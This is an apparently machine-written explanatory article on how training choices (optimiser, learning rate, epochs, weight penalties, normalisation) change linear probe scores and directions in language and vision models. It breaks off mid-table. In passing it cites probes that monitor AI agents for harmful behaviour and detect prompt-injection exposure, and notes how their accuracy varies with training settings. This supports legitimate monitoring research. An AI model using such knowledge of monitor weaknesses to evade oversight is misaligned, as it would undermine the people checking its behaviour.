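# How Training Choices Affect Linear Probe Results

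## What is a linear probe, and what is its score taken to show?

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that a researcher trains on a neural network's internal activations without changing the network. If such a simple model can predict a property of the input from the activations (a word's part of speech, say, or whether a sentence is true), researchers usually conclude that the network encodes that property in an accessible form. Probes take little compute to train and have become standard tools for comparing image models and studying large language models. A probe's score depends on both the network and how the researcher trained the probe.

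### Activations and the probe

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for an input are its activations. In a language model, the input is a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one activation vector per token.

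Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model with 32 layers, true and false sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." At each layer, they recorded the vector of 4,096 numbers at the final full stop. The model processes text from left to right, so only the last position can draw on the whole sentence. The researchers never adjust the model's weights, so a given sentence always yields the same vector at a given layer, which is called a frozen representation. Predicting from these vectors whether each sentence is true is an ordinary classification problem, with 4,096 input columns and a true or false label for every row.

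Write h for the vector. The probe consists of a weight vector w, also 4,096 numbers long, and a single number b, the bias:

p(true | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average training vector from every h and then leave out b. With more than two classes, w becomes a matrix W with one row per class, and the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), which turns the class scores into probabilities that sum to one. Linear probes are very small. The probe in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which monitors AI agents for harmful behaviour, has 8,193 trainable parameters on Llama-3.1-8B: 4,096 weights for the last token, 4,096 for the average over all tokens, and a bias.

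### Fitting it

Training means choosing w and b so as to make the cross-entropy loss small on N labelled sentences, where yᵢ is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns to "true":

L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

A true sentence adds 0.105 to the sum if the probe assigns it 0.9 and 2.303 if the probe assigns it 0.1, so confident mistakes add a lot to the sum.

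No formula gives the best w directly, so an optimiser searches for it in steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small batch of examples to estimate the direction in which the loss falls most steeply, then moves w a little in that direction. Adam does the same but adapts the step for each weight to the recent size of that weight's gradients. L-BFGS normally uses the whole training set and approximates the curvature of the loss, which allows longer steps in better directions. The learning rate sets the size of the steps, and a learning-rate schedule changes it during training. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero at every step. The L2 penalty is similar, but it adds α‖w‖² to the loss; *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this penalty and tunes α on a separate development set. Early stopping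 ends training once the loss on held-out validation data stops improving.

Researchers use the term "linear probe" for very different combinations of these ingredients. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) uses Adam with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and decays as 0.1/(1 + t/2). It trains for at most 50 epochs, stopping early if the validation loss stays above its minimum for more than three epochs. *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (2024) searches over 96 L2 penalty strengths, then runs L-BFGS for up to 1,000 iterations.

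Probes are commonly scored by accuracy or AUROC. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher probe output than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe that gives every true sentence a higher output than every false one gets 1. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups well but gives the false sentences higher outputs.

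### Where probes came from and what people use them for

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to 2015 work that trained classifiers on word embeddings. The name and the layer-by-layer approach come mostly from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted softmax probes at successive points of ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, to predict the class of the image. The validation error was 0.99 on the raw pixels and fell almost without interruption through the network, to 0.31 after the last block.

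That fall reflects a change in the form of the information, because a layer cannot contain information about the picture that the layer before it lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains everything in the picture, but nobody could spot the lion quickly by reading it. A linear probe measures how much of the information about a property a linear classifier can use, which can be far less than the layer contains.

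They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. A thermometer should give one reading, and they argued that a probe can too because the loss of a linear softmax classifier is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. This makes it meaningful to speak of the best probe at a layer, even if one only computes an approximation to it. They added that a researcher who finds the readings useful "should not worry too much about how close they are to optimality". That is sensible advice for someone debugging a network. In one of their examples, probes revealed that half of a 128-layer network carried no useful signal, and no plausible flaw in the fitting would have hidden that. The two main uses of probes since then place greater demands on the score.

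In computer vision, researchers use linear probes to compare image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector and are often pretrained without labels. The usual measure is the probe's test accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, trained its probe for 90 epochs at a learning rate of 1.6. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) instead tried three learning rates and three training lengths for every model and dataset and kept the best result. Encoders' scores can be so close that a different training recipe could change their order. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) examined 169 encoders, among which two leading methods on the same ResNet-50 architecture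 scored 73.7 and 74.2 per cent.

Researchers who study language models more often use probes to support claims about what a layer contains. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) combines probes with visualisations and interventions to argue that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of factual statements linearly. Others use probes to compare layers. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, probes separate simple true and false sentences about cities almost perfectly by layer 4, but they separate arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" well only much later in the network. Many researchers also want the weight vector w itself, which they interpret as the direction along which the model encodes truth. They can then monitor a running model by projecting its activations onto that direction, or steer it by shifting the activations along it. Two training recipes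 that yield the same score may not yield the same direction.

### Three things in one score

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the error of any learning system into parts, and their split fits probes well. Let R be the expected loss on new sentences from the same population. Call "best" the linear probe with the lowest R, which only unlimited data could identify. Call "fit" the linear probe with the lowest loss on the N training sentences, and "got" the probe that the researcher actually holds when training ends. Then

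R(got) = R(best) + [R(fit) − R(best)] + [R(got) − R(fit)]

The first bracket is the estimation error, and the second is the optimisation error. The approximation error is the amount by which R(best) exceeds the loss of the best predictor of any kind. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this division, with approximation, statistical and optimisation error.

R(best) measures what is linearly readable from a layer, which is what people want to know when they ask what the layer encodes. It depends on the network, the layer, the token position and the population of sentences, but not on the optimiser or the number of epochs. Rescaling the inputs doesn't change it either, because w can compensate.

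A probe's score can also reflect what the probe itself learned in training. A probe with 4,096 weights can usually label all 354 sentences in one of Marks and Tegmark's datasets perfectly, even if the labels have nothing to do with truth. What it memorises lowers its score on unrelated new sentences, but test sentences are often related to training sentences. If most training sentences about Paris happen to be true, and the same holds in the test set, a probe that has merely learned to recognise "Paris" will score higher on the test. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe reads structure from the representation or "has just learned the task". To tell the two apart, they proposed control tasks, which use random labels that a probe can only memorise. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their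 skill as well as their materials.

An optimiser that stops early or takes steps that are too small leaves the probe short of the best fit to the training data. This usually lowers the score. But the second bracket can also be negative, because a probe that stops early has had less time to memorise and may do better on new sentences than the one that minimises the training loss. Training length therefore affects both how much the probe memorises and how close it gets to the best fit, and one cannot tell from the final score alone which of them changed.

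Training choices affect both brackets but do not change R(best). For example, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses linear probes to detect whether a model has been exposed to malicious instructions planted in outside material. Mean AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.964 when the batch size increased from 64 to 512, with the model (Qwen3-8B), the three layers, the ten epochs and the learning rate of 0.003 all held constant. The smaller batch means about eight times as many steps, so its lower AUROC is not simply due to too little training. Noisy steps or overfitting could each explain it.

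Researchers commonly use the same training settings for every probe as a safeguard, but identical settings can still leave some probes further than others from the best probe for their layer. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026), a study of hospital records, keeps its settings identical across models and layers and concludes that differences in score therefore reflect the representations. This conclusion is too quick, because fifty epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001 may be enough for a layer with large activations but too few for one with small activations. The study did check other learning rates over a fourfold range, but only on the embeddings from one layer of one model, so the check provides little evidence about comparisons between layers.

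The same gap appears in a more careful accounting by Dubois and colleagues, who divide the error of a probed image encoder into four parts. Two of these are "usability" (how well a linear probe could do with unlimited data) and "probe generalisation" (the loss from having limited data). They found that probe generalisation is the larger of the two for recent encoders. It can change which encoder ranks higher. One encoder beat another by 76 to 74 per cent with all of ImageNet's labels, but lost by 37 to 63 with three labelled images per class. None of the four parts covers optimisation, however. They estimate usability from the probe's training error, so if a probe were not fully trained, the extra error would be attributed to the encoder. They tuned their probes well, which limits this problem.

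### High scores and low scores

A probe can score highly for reasons other than the one researchers hope for. The network may not have learned anything. Alain and Bengio found that random layers alone reduced probe error from 8 to 2 per cent in an untrained network for handwritten digits. The probe may also have found a related property. At layers 4 to 10, Poulis and colleagues found truth probes that were almost perfect on plain sentences but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so these probes were not detecting truth in general. Better optimisation would not have fixed this. Finally, as Belinkov and most later reviewers stress, the model may never use a property that a probe can read.

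Low scores get less scrutiny. Belinkov quotes early studies that took failure to train a good classifier as evidence that the property was missing from the representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists that conclusion among the inappropriate uses of probing, and attributes a low score to either the absence of the property or a probe that is not expressive enough. A score can also be low because the probe had too few labels and overfit, or because training ended too far from the best linear probe. For example, an AUROC of 0.70 at layer 3 and 0.95 at layer 20 may reflect the depth at which the model computes whether Paris is in France, or only a learning rate that suited layer 20 better than layer 3.

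## Why do optimiser and training length matter when the probe is so simple?

The optimiser and training length can change a probe's results even though its loss is convex, because training usually stops before it reaches the best probe. Alain and Bengio's comparison of a probe to a thermometer relies on that convexity. If every sound optimiser ended at the same best probe, the choice between SGD and Adam, or between ten epochs and a hundred, would affect only the computing time. But gradient descent can need many thousands of steps to fit the weight for a direction in which the activations vary little. There may also be no minimum to reach. When some linear classifier labels the training data without error, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and different optimisers move the weights in different directions.

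### How much gradient descent has fitted after t steps

Squared loss is the easiest case, because the whole path of gradient descent has an exact formula. Give true sentences the label y = +1 and false ones y = −1, subtract the mean from the activations, and minimise half the average of (y − w·h)². Now describe the activations by their principal components, a set of perpendicular axes along which they are uncorrelated. The activations have some variance v along each axis, and the weight for one axis changes independently of the others:

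w(t+1) = w(t) + η(c − v·w(t))

Here η is the learning rate, and c is the average product of the label and the activation's coordinate on that axis. The weight stops changing at w* = c/v. Every step multiplies the remaining gap, w* − w(t), by 1 − ηv, so a probe that starts from zero has reached

w(t) = w* · [1 − (1 − ηv)^t]

The bracket is the fraction of the signal that the probe has fitted. With η = 0.5 and v = 1, this fraction is 50 per cent after one step and 99.9 per cent after ten. With the same η and v = 0.001, it is 5 per cent after 100 steps, 39 per cent after 1,000 and 99 per cent after 10,000.

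A larger learning rate would help, but if ηv exceeds 2 along any axis, the gap on that axis grows with every step and training diverges. The axis with the largest variance therefore limits the learning rate for all the others, and the ratio between the largest and smallest variances determines how many steps the probe needs. Language models often have a few activation dimensions with far larger values than the rest, which makes this ratio large.

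The formula also explains why probes on two layers can train at different speeds under identical settings. If one layer's activations are ten times larger than another's but otherwise the same, its variances are a hundred times larger, and its probe makes the same progress in about a hundredth of the steps. Cross-entropy behaves similarly at the start of training, but its curvature near w = 0 is a quarter of the squared loss's, so a direction of variance v initially fits at the speed that a direction of variance v/4 would under squared loss.

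### When slow fitting changes the accuracy

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the probe's output. If a single direction carries all the information about the label, a probe whose weight on that direction has reached 5 per cent of its final value already labels every sentence as the fully trained probe would. AUROC is also the same, because the order of the outputs doesn't change. Slow fitting matters when different directions push the output towards different labels.

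Suppose the activations have two coordinates. The first, x1, is always +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 80 per cent of the time. The second, x2, equals 0.03 times the label, so it always has the right sign but is small. The best probe puts zero weight on x1 and a weight of 1/0.03 ≈ 33.3 on x2.

Write u = 0.03·w2 for the amount that x2 adds to the output in the correct direction. On the 20 per cent of sentences where x1 is wrong, the probe gives the right label only if u is larger than w1. The average of x1 times the label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and gradient descent on the squared loss gives

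change in w1 per step = η(0.6 − w1 − 0.6u)

change in u per step = 0.0009·η(1 − 0.6w1 − u)

The factor 0.0009 is 0.03². It appears because x2's small size reduces both the gradient for w2 and the effect of w2 on the output. The first weight settles quickly, at w1 ≈ 0.6(1 − u), and then follows u down. Putting this into the second line gives a change in u of 0.000576·η(1 − u) per step, and so

1 − u ≈ exp(−0.000576·S)

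where S is the sum of all the learning rates so far. The errors disappear when u overtakes w1, that is, when u = 0.6(1 − u), or u = 0.375. Then exp(−0.000576·S) = 0.625, and S = 0.470/0.000576 ≈ 816. At a constant rate of 0.5 that takes about 1,630 steps. Until then the accuracy is 80 per cent, and after that it is 100 per cent.

Changing one setting at a time gives these results:

| Training recipe | When accuracy reaches 100% |
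|---|---|
| Gradient descent, rate 0.5 throughout | about step 1,630 |
| Rate cut tenfold at step 500 | about step 11,800 |
| Rate lowered from 0.5 to 0 along a half cosine wave over 3,000 steps | never |
| x2 rescaled to unit variance | step 1 |
| Momentum of 0.9 | about step 170 |
| Adam, rate 0.01 | step 1,250 at the earliest |
| Adam, rate 0.001 | step 12,500 at the earliest |
| Newton's method | step 1 |
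| L2 penalty with α = 0.001, trained to the minimum | never |
| Cross-entropy instead of squared loss | about step 8,400 |

A learning-rate schedule matters here only through S, the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which must reach 816. By step 500 the sum is 250, and the remaining 566 takes another 11,320 steps at a rate of 0.05. The cosine schedule has an average rate of 0.25, so its sum after 3,000 steps is only 750. The training loss is completely flat by then because the learning rate has reached zero, and the researcher might mistake this for convergence.

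With x2 rescaled to unit variance, the first step from zero gives w1 = 0.3 and w2 = 0.5, so x2 already has the larger weight. Standardisation rescales every dimension this way, as does a batch normalisation layer in front of the probe, which is common in vision. Neither removes every slow direction. If two dimensions are nearly identical and the information lies in the small difference between them, both can have unit variance while their difference has almost no variance.

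Momentum adds up past gradients with decreasing weights. In the usual form with a coefficient of 0.9, each gradient eventually contributes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times as much as it would without momentum, so momentum acts like a learning rate ten times larger along directions where the probe learns slowly.

To remove the errors, w2 has to reach 0.375/0.03 = 12.5, and Adam moves it by at most about one learning rate per step. Adam scales each weight's steps separately, which makes up for the small gradient, but each unit of w2 still has only a small effect on the output. Adam therefore removes one of the two factors of 0.03, while rescaling removes both. At a learning rate of 0.001, which is common for Adam, it is slower on this example than plain gradient descent at 0.5.

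Newton's method divides the gradient along each principal axis by the curvature there, which is v for squared loss, so it fits every direction completely in one step, whatever its variance. L-BFGS with exact line searches would need at most two steps on this two-weight problem. Second-order solvers are therefore much less sensitive to the scale of the inputs, as long as the loss has a minimum and there is no penalty on the weights.

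### Early stopping as regularisation

An L2 penalty also limits how much the probe fits along the weak directions. Ridge regression adds (α/2)‖w‖² to the squared loss, and its solution along a direction of variance v is w* · v/(v + α). Gradient descent produces nearly the same pattern if α is about 1/(ηt). For v = 0.001 and η = 0.5, gradient descent reaches 5, 39 and 99 per cent of w* after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, while ridge regression with the matching penalties reaches 5, 33 and 83 per cent.

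Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that, for infinitely small steps, the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge solution. No single α makes the two solutions equal in every direction. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) notes that an exact match would require a separate stopping time for each direction.

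Ali and colleagues also showed that every step of gradient descent from zero solves a penalised problem exactly, if the penalty may differ between directions. The penalty on a direction of variance v after t steps is

v / [(1 − ηv)^(−t) − 1]

After 1,000 steps at η = 0.5, the equivalent ridge penalty is 0.0015 for v = 0.001, 0.00007 for v = 0.01 and practically zero for v = 1. Training a probe for a fixed number of epochs therefore regularises it, even if the researcher reports no regularisation, and the effect is strongest along the directions that vary least.

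Training to convergence with an explicit penalty makes the result depend on α instead of the number of steps. In the two-feature example, any α above about 0.00096 leaves w1 larger than u at the minimum, so the fully converged probe stays at 80 per cent. The effect of the penalty also depends on the scale of the inputs, since a small feature needs a large weight, and a large weight increases the penalty. An advantage of an explicit penalty is that the researcher can report α as a single number, which has the same meaning for any optimiser that reaches the minimum.

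Whether the probe should use the weak directions depends on what they contain. In the example, x2 works equally well on new sentences, so a short run misses information that the network encodes. But when a probe has 4,096 weights and a few hundred training sentences, many low-variance directions match the training labels by chance. If x2 were one of those, 80 per cent would be the right answer, and longer training would lower the test accuracy.

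### When the loss has no minimum

A probe with more weights than training examples, as with Marks and Tegmark's 354 sentences, can usually fit any labels. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives the short proof. If the n activation vectors are linearly independent, some weight vector w solves all n equations w·h = y, and that w labels every training example correctly.

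Cross-entropy loss has no minimum on such data. Let mᵢ = yᵢ(w·hᵢ) be the margin of sentence i, which is positive when the probe labels it correctly. The sentence contributes log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) to the loss. Once all the margins are positive, doubling w doubles them and lowers every term. The loss therefore approaches zero without reaching it. The weights grow without limit, but their direction, w/‖w‖, can converge. This direction determines the probe's accuracy, and researchers use it to steer or monitor a model.

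*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction. This is the unit-length weight vector whose smallest training margin is largest, and a hard-margin support vector machine finds the same direction. Gradient descent converges to it because the loss has an exponential tail. Once the weights are large, a sentence's influence on w is proportional to e^(−m), where m is its margin, so a sentence with a margin of 20 has about 1/22,000 of the influence of one with a margin of 10. Soon only the sentences closest to the boundary have a noticeable effect, and w becomes a combination of their activation vectors.

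They also worked out the speed. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and, for almost every dataset, ρ(t) stays bounded. The error in the direction is roughly ρ divided by log t, so it shrinks at a rate of order 1/log t. To halve it, one has to square the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. The loss itself falls much faster, as 1/t. A probe can have a tiny, apparently flat training loss while its direction is still turning.

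Neither the starting point nor the learning rate changes this limit. Soudry and colleagues assumed a sufficiently small rate, but *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extended the result to any constant rate, including rates so large that the loss goes up and down during training. The learning rate does affect how quickly training approaches the limit. The gradients vanish as the margins grow, so Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed learning rates that grow to compensate, and for exponential loss they improved the speed of convergence from 1/log t to log t/√t. Researchers usually choose schedules for probes that lower the rate instead. If the learning rate falls as 1/t, the sum of the rates grows only as log t, and the length of w grows only as log log t.

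The treatment of the bias also affects the limit. Soudry and colleagues point out that if b is the weight on an additional input that always equals 1, gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the length of w and b together, which gives a slightly different boundary from a standard support vector machine's.

### When to stop on separable data

The growth of the weights makes validation loss a poor guide to accuracy. If the maximum-margin probe gets even one validation example wrong, the penalty for that example increases with the size of the weights, so the validation loss eventually rises like log t, even though the error rate may still be falling. Soudry and colleagues observed this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. They recommend monitoring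 the error instead of the loss. They trained a whole network, not a probe on frozen activations, but the argument about growing weights applies directly to a probe. Recipes that stop training when the validation loss stops improving, such as the one in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, may therefore stop while accuracy is still rising.

Wu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, the labels contain real noise, so no classifier can be perfect on new data, but there are enough dimensions to separate the training data. Gradient descent first gets close to the true probabilities and then moves away from them. With a well-chosen stopping time, the expected loss on new data approaches the best possible value as the number of examples grows. If training never stops, that loss becomes infinite. Training too long can also raise the error rate. For a broad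 class of these problems, the number of examples needed grows polynomially with the accuracy wanted for a well-stopped probe, but exponentially for any classifier that fits the training data perfectly. The proof uses the true weights to choose the stopping time, so it shows that a good time exists but doesn't give researchers a way to find it.

These results are compatible because they concern different data. Noise here means the part of the label that a linear probe cannot predict from the layer, which can be large even when the labels are certainly correct. For example, Paris is certainly in France, but if an early layer does not yet represent that fact, the label is mostly noise for a probe on that layer. The probe can then separate the training sentences only by memorising them, and further training is likely to do harm. In a later layer where true and false sentences are cleanly separated,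 further training widens the margin and may help. The same number of epochs can therefore be too many for one layer and too few for another in the same model.

An L2 penalty roughly substitutes for stopping early. Wu and colleagues proved that, for smooth convex losses, the weights from gradient descent and those from a matching L2 penalty differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. These are worst-case bounds, and in some settings the two paths converge, but 45 degrees is a weak guarantee for someone who wants to use the direction itself.

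### Why Adam goes somewhere else

Suppose the training set has just two activation vectors, (3, 1) with the label "true" and (−3, −1) with the label "false". Every gradient is a multiple of (3, 1), so weights trained by gradient descent from zero point along (3, 1). Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by that coordinate's recent size, which makes the two coordinates equal, so its weights point along (1, 1). Both probes label both examples correctly, but their directions are 27 degrees apart.

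The same thing happens on larger datasets. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proved that Adam also maximises the smallest margin, but relative to the largest single weight (the maximum ℓ∞ margin), whereas gradient descent maximises it relative to the length of the weight vector (the maximum ℓ2 margin). Adam tends to use many dimensions at similar strength, while gradient descent gives more weight to dimensions with large values. Adam's solution also depends on the coordinate axes. If you rotate all the activations, gradient descent finds the rotated version of the same probe, but Adam generally does not.

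Adam also approaches its limit faster. If the learning rate falls as t^(−a) with a below 1, Adam's gap to the maximum ℓ∞ margin shrinks like a power of t, while gradient descent's gap to its own limit shrinks only logarithmically. Zhang and colleagues ran both optimisers for a million steps on 50 random points in 50 dimensions, with random labels. Adam approached the maximum ℓ∞ margin, and gradient descent, with or without momentum, approached the maximum ℓ2 margin. They chose this dataset from ten because the two solutions differed most on it, so the experiment shows that the difference exists but gives little evidence of its usual size.

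An earlier proof seems to contradict theirs. In *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed that Adam ends up at the ℓ2 solution, just like gradient descent. The results differ because Zhang and colleagues left out ε, a small constant that Adam adds to the number it divides the gradient by, to avoid dividing by zero. Wang and colleagues kept ε, which is 10^(−8) by default in PyTorch. Eventually the gradients become much smaller than ε, so Adam divides every coordinate by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent.

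*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that full-batch Adam with a small ε takes a very long time to move away from the ℓ∞ solution. The updates start to look like gradient descent fairly early, but by then the weights are already long and point close to that solution, and the later steps are too small to turn them quickly. The number of steps needed grows like a power of 1/ε if the learning rate falls as 1/√t, and exponentially in a power of 1/ε if it falls as 1/t.

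They ran Adam with the 1/√t schedule on eight artificial datasets of 64 points in 128 dimensions. At the smallest ε, 10^(−11), about 83 per cent of the gap to the best ℓ2 margin remained even after the updates had become almost proportional to the gradient. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* uses a schedule of the slower 1/t type. A probe trained with full-batch Adam on separable data will probably stay much closer to the ℓ∞ solution than to the ℓ2 one for any practical length of training.

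Batch size can also change which solution Adam converges to. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied Adam with one example per step. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, full-batch Adam converged to the ℓ∞ solution, but single-example Adam went in a different direction, closer to the ℓ2 solution. They also constructed datasets on which single-example Adam provably reaches the ℓ2 solution exactly. The difference arises because single-example Adam measures the size of individual gradients, which can be large even when their average is small. SGD has the same limit at every batch size, so batch size affects only the path it takes. Little of the theory covers batches of 64 to 512, which lie between the single-example and full-batch extremes.

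Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent with momentum converges to the same ℓ2 maximum-margin direction as without momentum, whether each step uses the full dataset or a mini-batch.

Second-order solvers produce yet another kind of probe. Suppose Newton's method minimises cross-entropy from w = 0, with fewer examples than dimensions, and always takes the shortest step that solves Newton's equations. Each step then raises a margin m by 1 + e^(−m). All the margins start at zero, so they rise together, by 2 at the first step and by little more than 1 at each later one. Because the margins stay equal, w points in the direction of the shortest exact least-squares fit to the labels, which is generally not the maximum-margin direction. After ten steps the loss is around 10^(−5). L-BFGS only approximates the curvature and need not follow this path, but it also lowers the loss quickly. Without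 a penalty, the probe it returns depends on the tolerance at which it stops.

A fixed L2 penalty gives the training objective a single finite minimum on separable data. L-BFGS normally finds it quickly, and gradient descent finds it if the run is long enough. This minimum is generally not the maximum-margin solution, but Soudry and colleagues cite earlier work showing that its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero.

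Weight decay and an L2 penalty are equivalent for SGD but not for Adam. If the penalty is added to Adam's loss, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest. AdamW, a common variant, instead shrinks the weights directly at each step. With a decay coefficient λ, this pulls a weight back by ηλ|w| per step, while the gradient part moves it by roughly η at most, so no weight can grow much beyond 1/λ. A coefficient of 0.01 caps each weight at about 100. Zhang and colleagues mention a matching result by Xie and Li that if AdamW converges, its limit meets the optimality conditions of a problem that restricts the largest single weight. Training a probe to convergence with AdamW therefore solves a different problem from doing so with SGD, even when the decay coefficient is the same.

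## How far have probe results on vision models moved with the training recipe?

Changing the probe's training recipe has shifted the same image encoder's ImageNet accuracy by as much as 35 percentage points and has reversed the ranking of two encoders. Most of these differences shrink to about one point when researchers normalise the activations before passing them to the probe. Image encoders are well suited to measuring these effects because many research groups run the same test. They train the probe to classify about 1.3 million labelled ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, then score it on 50,000 others. With that many test images, an accuracy near 75 per cent has a sampling error of about 0.2 points.

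### Hundreds of epochs for a linear classifier

Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, found that a probe trained by SGD may need hundreds of epochs. They were comparing self-supervised encoders, which learn from unlabelled images by solving an artificial task, such as predicting which of four angles (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees) an image has been rotated by. They trained probes on an encoder that had learned this rotation task, using a batch size of 2,048 and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold twice. They varied only when the first drop came, after 30, 120 or 480 epochs. Every run then lasted another 40 epochs, with the second drop halfway through those 40.

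The longest run, of about 500 epochs, gave the highest accuracy, and encoders from three other artificial tasks showed the same pattern. Kolesnikov and colleagues plotted these results without stating the accuracies, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. The runs differed in the sum of their learning rates, which determines how far gradient descent gets along slow directions. The sums were equivalent to about 32, 122 and 482 epochs at the starting rate. The 40 epochs after the learning rate first dropped contributed only 2.2 to each sum.

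Other researchers trained their probes for much less time. *A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019) used 36 epochs, starting at a rate of 0.01 and dividing it by five at epochs 5, 15 and 25, which amounts to 7.5 epochs at the starting rate. Its probing procedure came from RotNet, the original network for the rotation task. Kolesnikov and colleagues reported 55.4 per cent for their best rotation encoder against a published 38.7 for RotNet, and credited their choice of architecture, but some of that gain may come from training the probe for longer. Their rotation encoders still ranged from 14.6 to 53.7 per cent when they fitted all the probes with the same solver, so architecture matters as well.

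That solver was L-BFGS. For most of the study, they computed the activations once and ran L-BFGS for up to 800 updates with a small L2 penalty. They switched to SGD only to compare their best encoder for each task with earlier publications, so these four encoders have a score from each optimiser:

| Task the encoder learned from | L-BFGS | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 53.7 | 55.4 |
| Relative position of two patches | 50.5 | 51.4 |
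| Recognising distorted copies of an image | 47.7 | 46.0 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 45.4 | 44.6 |

The order of the tasks is the same in both columns, but the first encoder's lead over the third grows from 6.0 to 9.4 points. This table can't show whether the optimiser caused the increase, because the SGD scores come from ImageNet's official validation images, while the L-BFGS scores come from 50,000 images held out from the training set. The SGD probes also trained on randomly cropped images.

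Most of the later recipes discussed below last 90 or 100 epochs. *EquiMod* (2022) trains its probe for 90 epochs with a cosine schedule and describes this as enough for convergence. A flat curve at the end of a cosine schedule would be weak evidence of convergence. Some evidence suggests that the recipe matters little for certain encoders. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* reports similar results when it replaces the probe's usual optimiser with LARS, which adjusts the step size for each layer and suits very large batches.

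### Probing one encoder with another encoder's recipe

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*, tested the effect of the recipe directly by probing each of seven encoders released by other groups with recipes from three different groups. Six were self-supervised: DINO, MoCo v3, MAE, Mugs, iBOT and MSN. DINO learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, MoCo v3 learns to recognise two altered versions of the same photograph, and MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. Mugs, iBOT and MSN combine several such tasks. The seventh, DeiT, was trained on ImageNet's labels. All seven are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. MAE was larger than the others because its developers had not released a small version.

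The three recipes came from the developers of DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE:

| Setting | DINO's recipe | MoCo v3's recipe | MAE's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Steps, roughly | 117,000 | 26,000 | 6,600 |
| Optimiser | SGD | SGD | LARS |
| Learning rate as listed | 0.001 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Layers the probe reads (small encoders) | last four | last one | last one |
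| Batch normalisation before the probe | no | no | yes |

All three lower the learning rate along a cosine curve and use no weight decay. Lee and colleagues then repeated the DINO and MoCo v3 recipes with batch normalisation added and everything else unchanged. The probes reached these accuracies, in per cent:

| Encoder | DINO's recipe | MoCo v3's recipe | MAE's recipe | DINO's, normalised | MoCo v3's, normalised |
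|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (supervised) | 79.43 | 78.85 | 79.23 | 79.33 | 78.83 |
| Mugs | 77.94 | 72.42 | 77.67 | 77.53 | 76.03 |
| iBOT | 77.83 | 71.48 | 76.87 | 77.18 | 75.90 |
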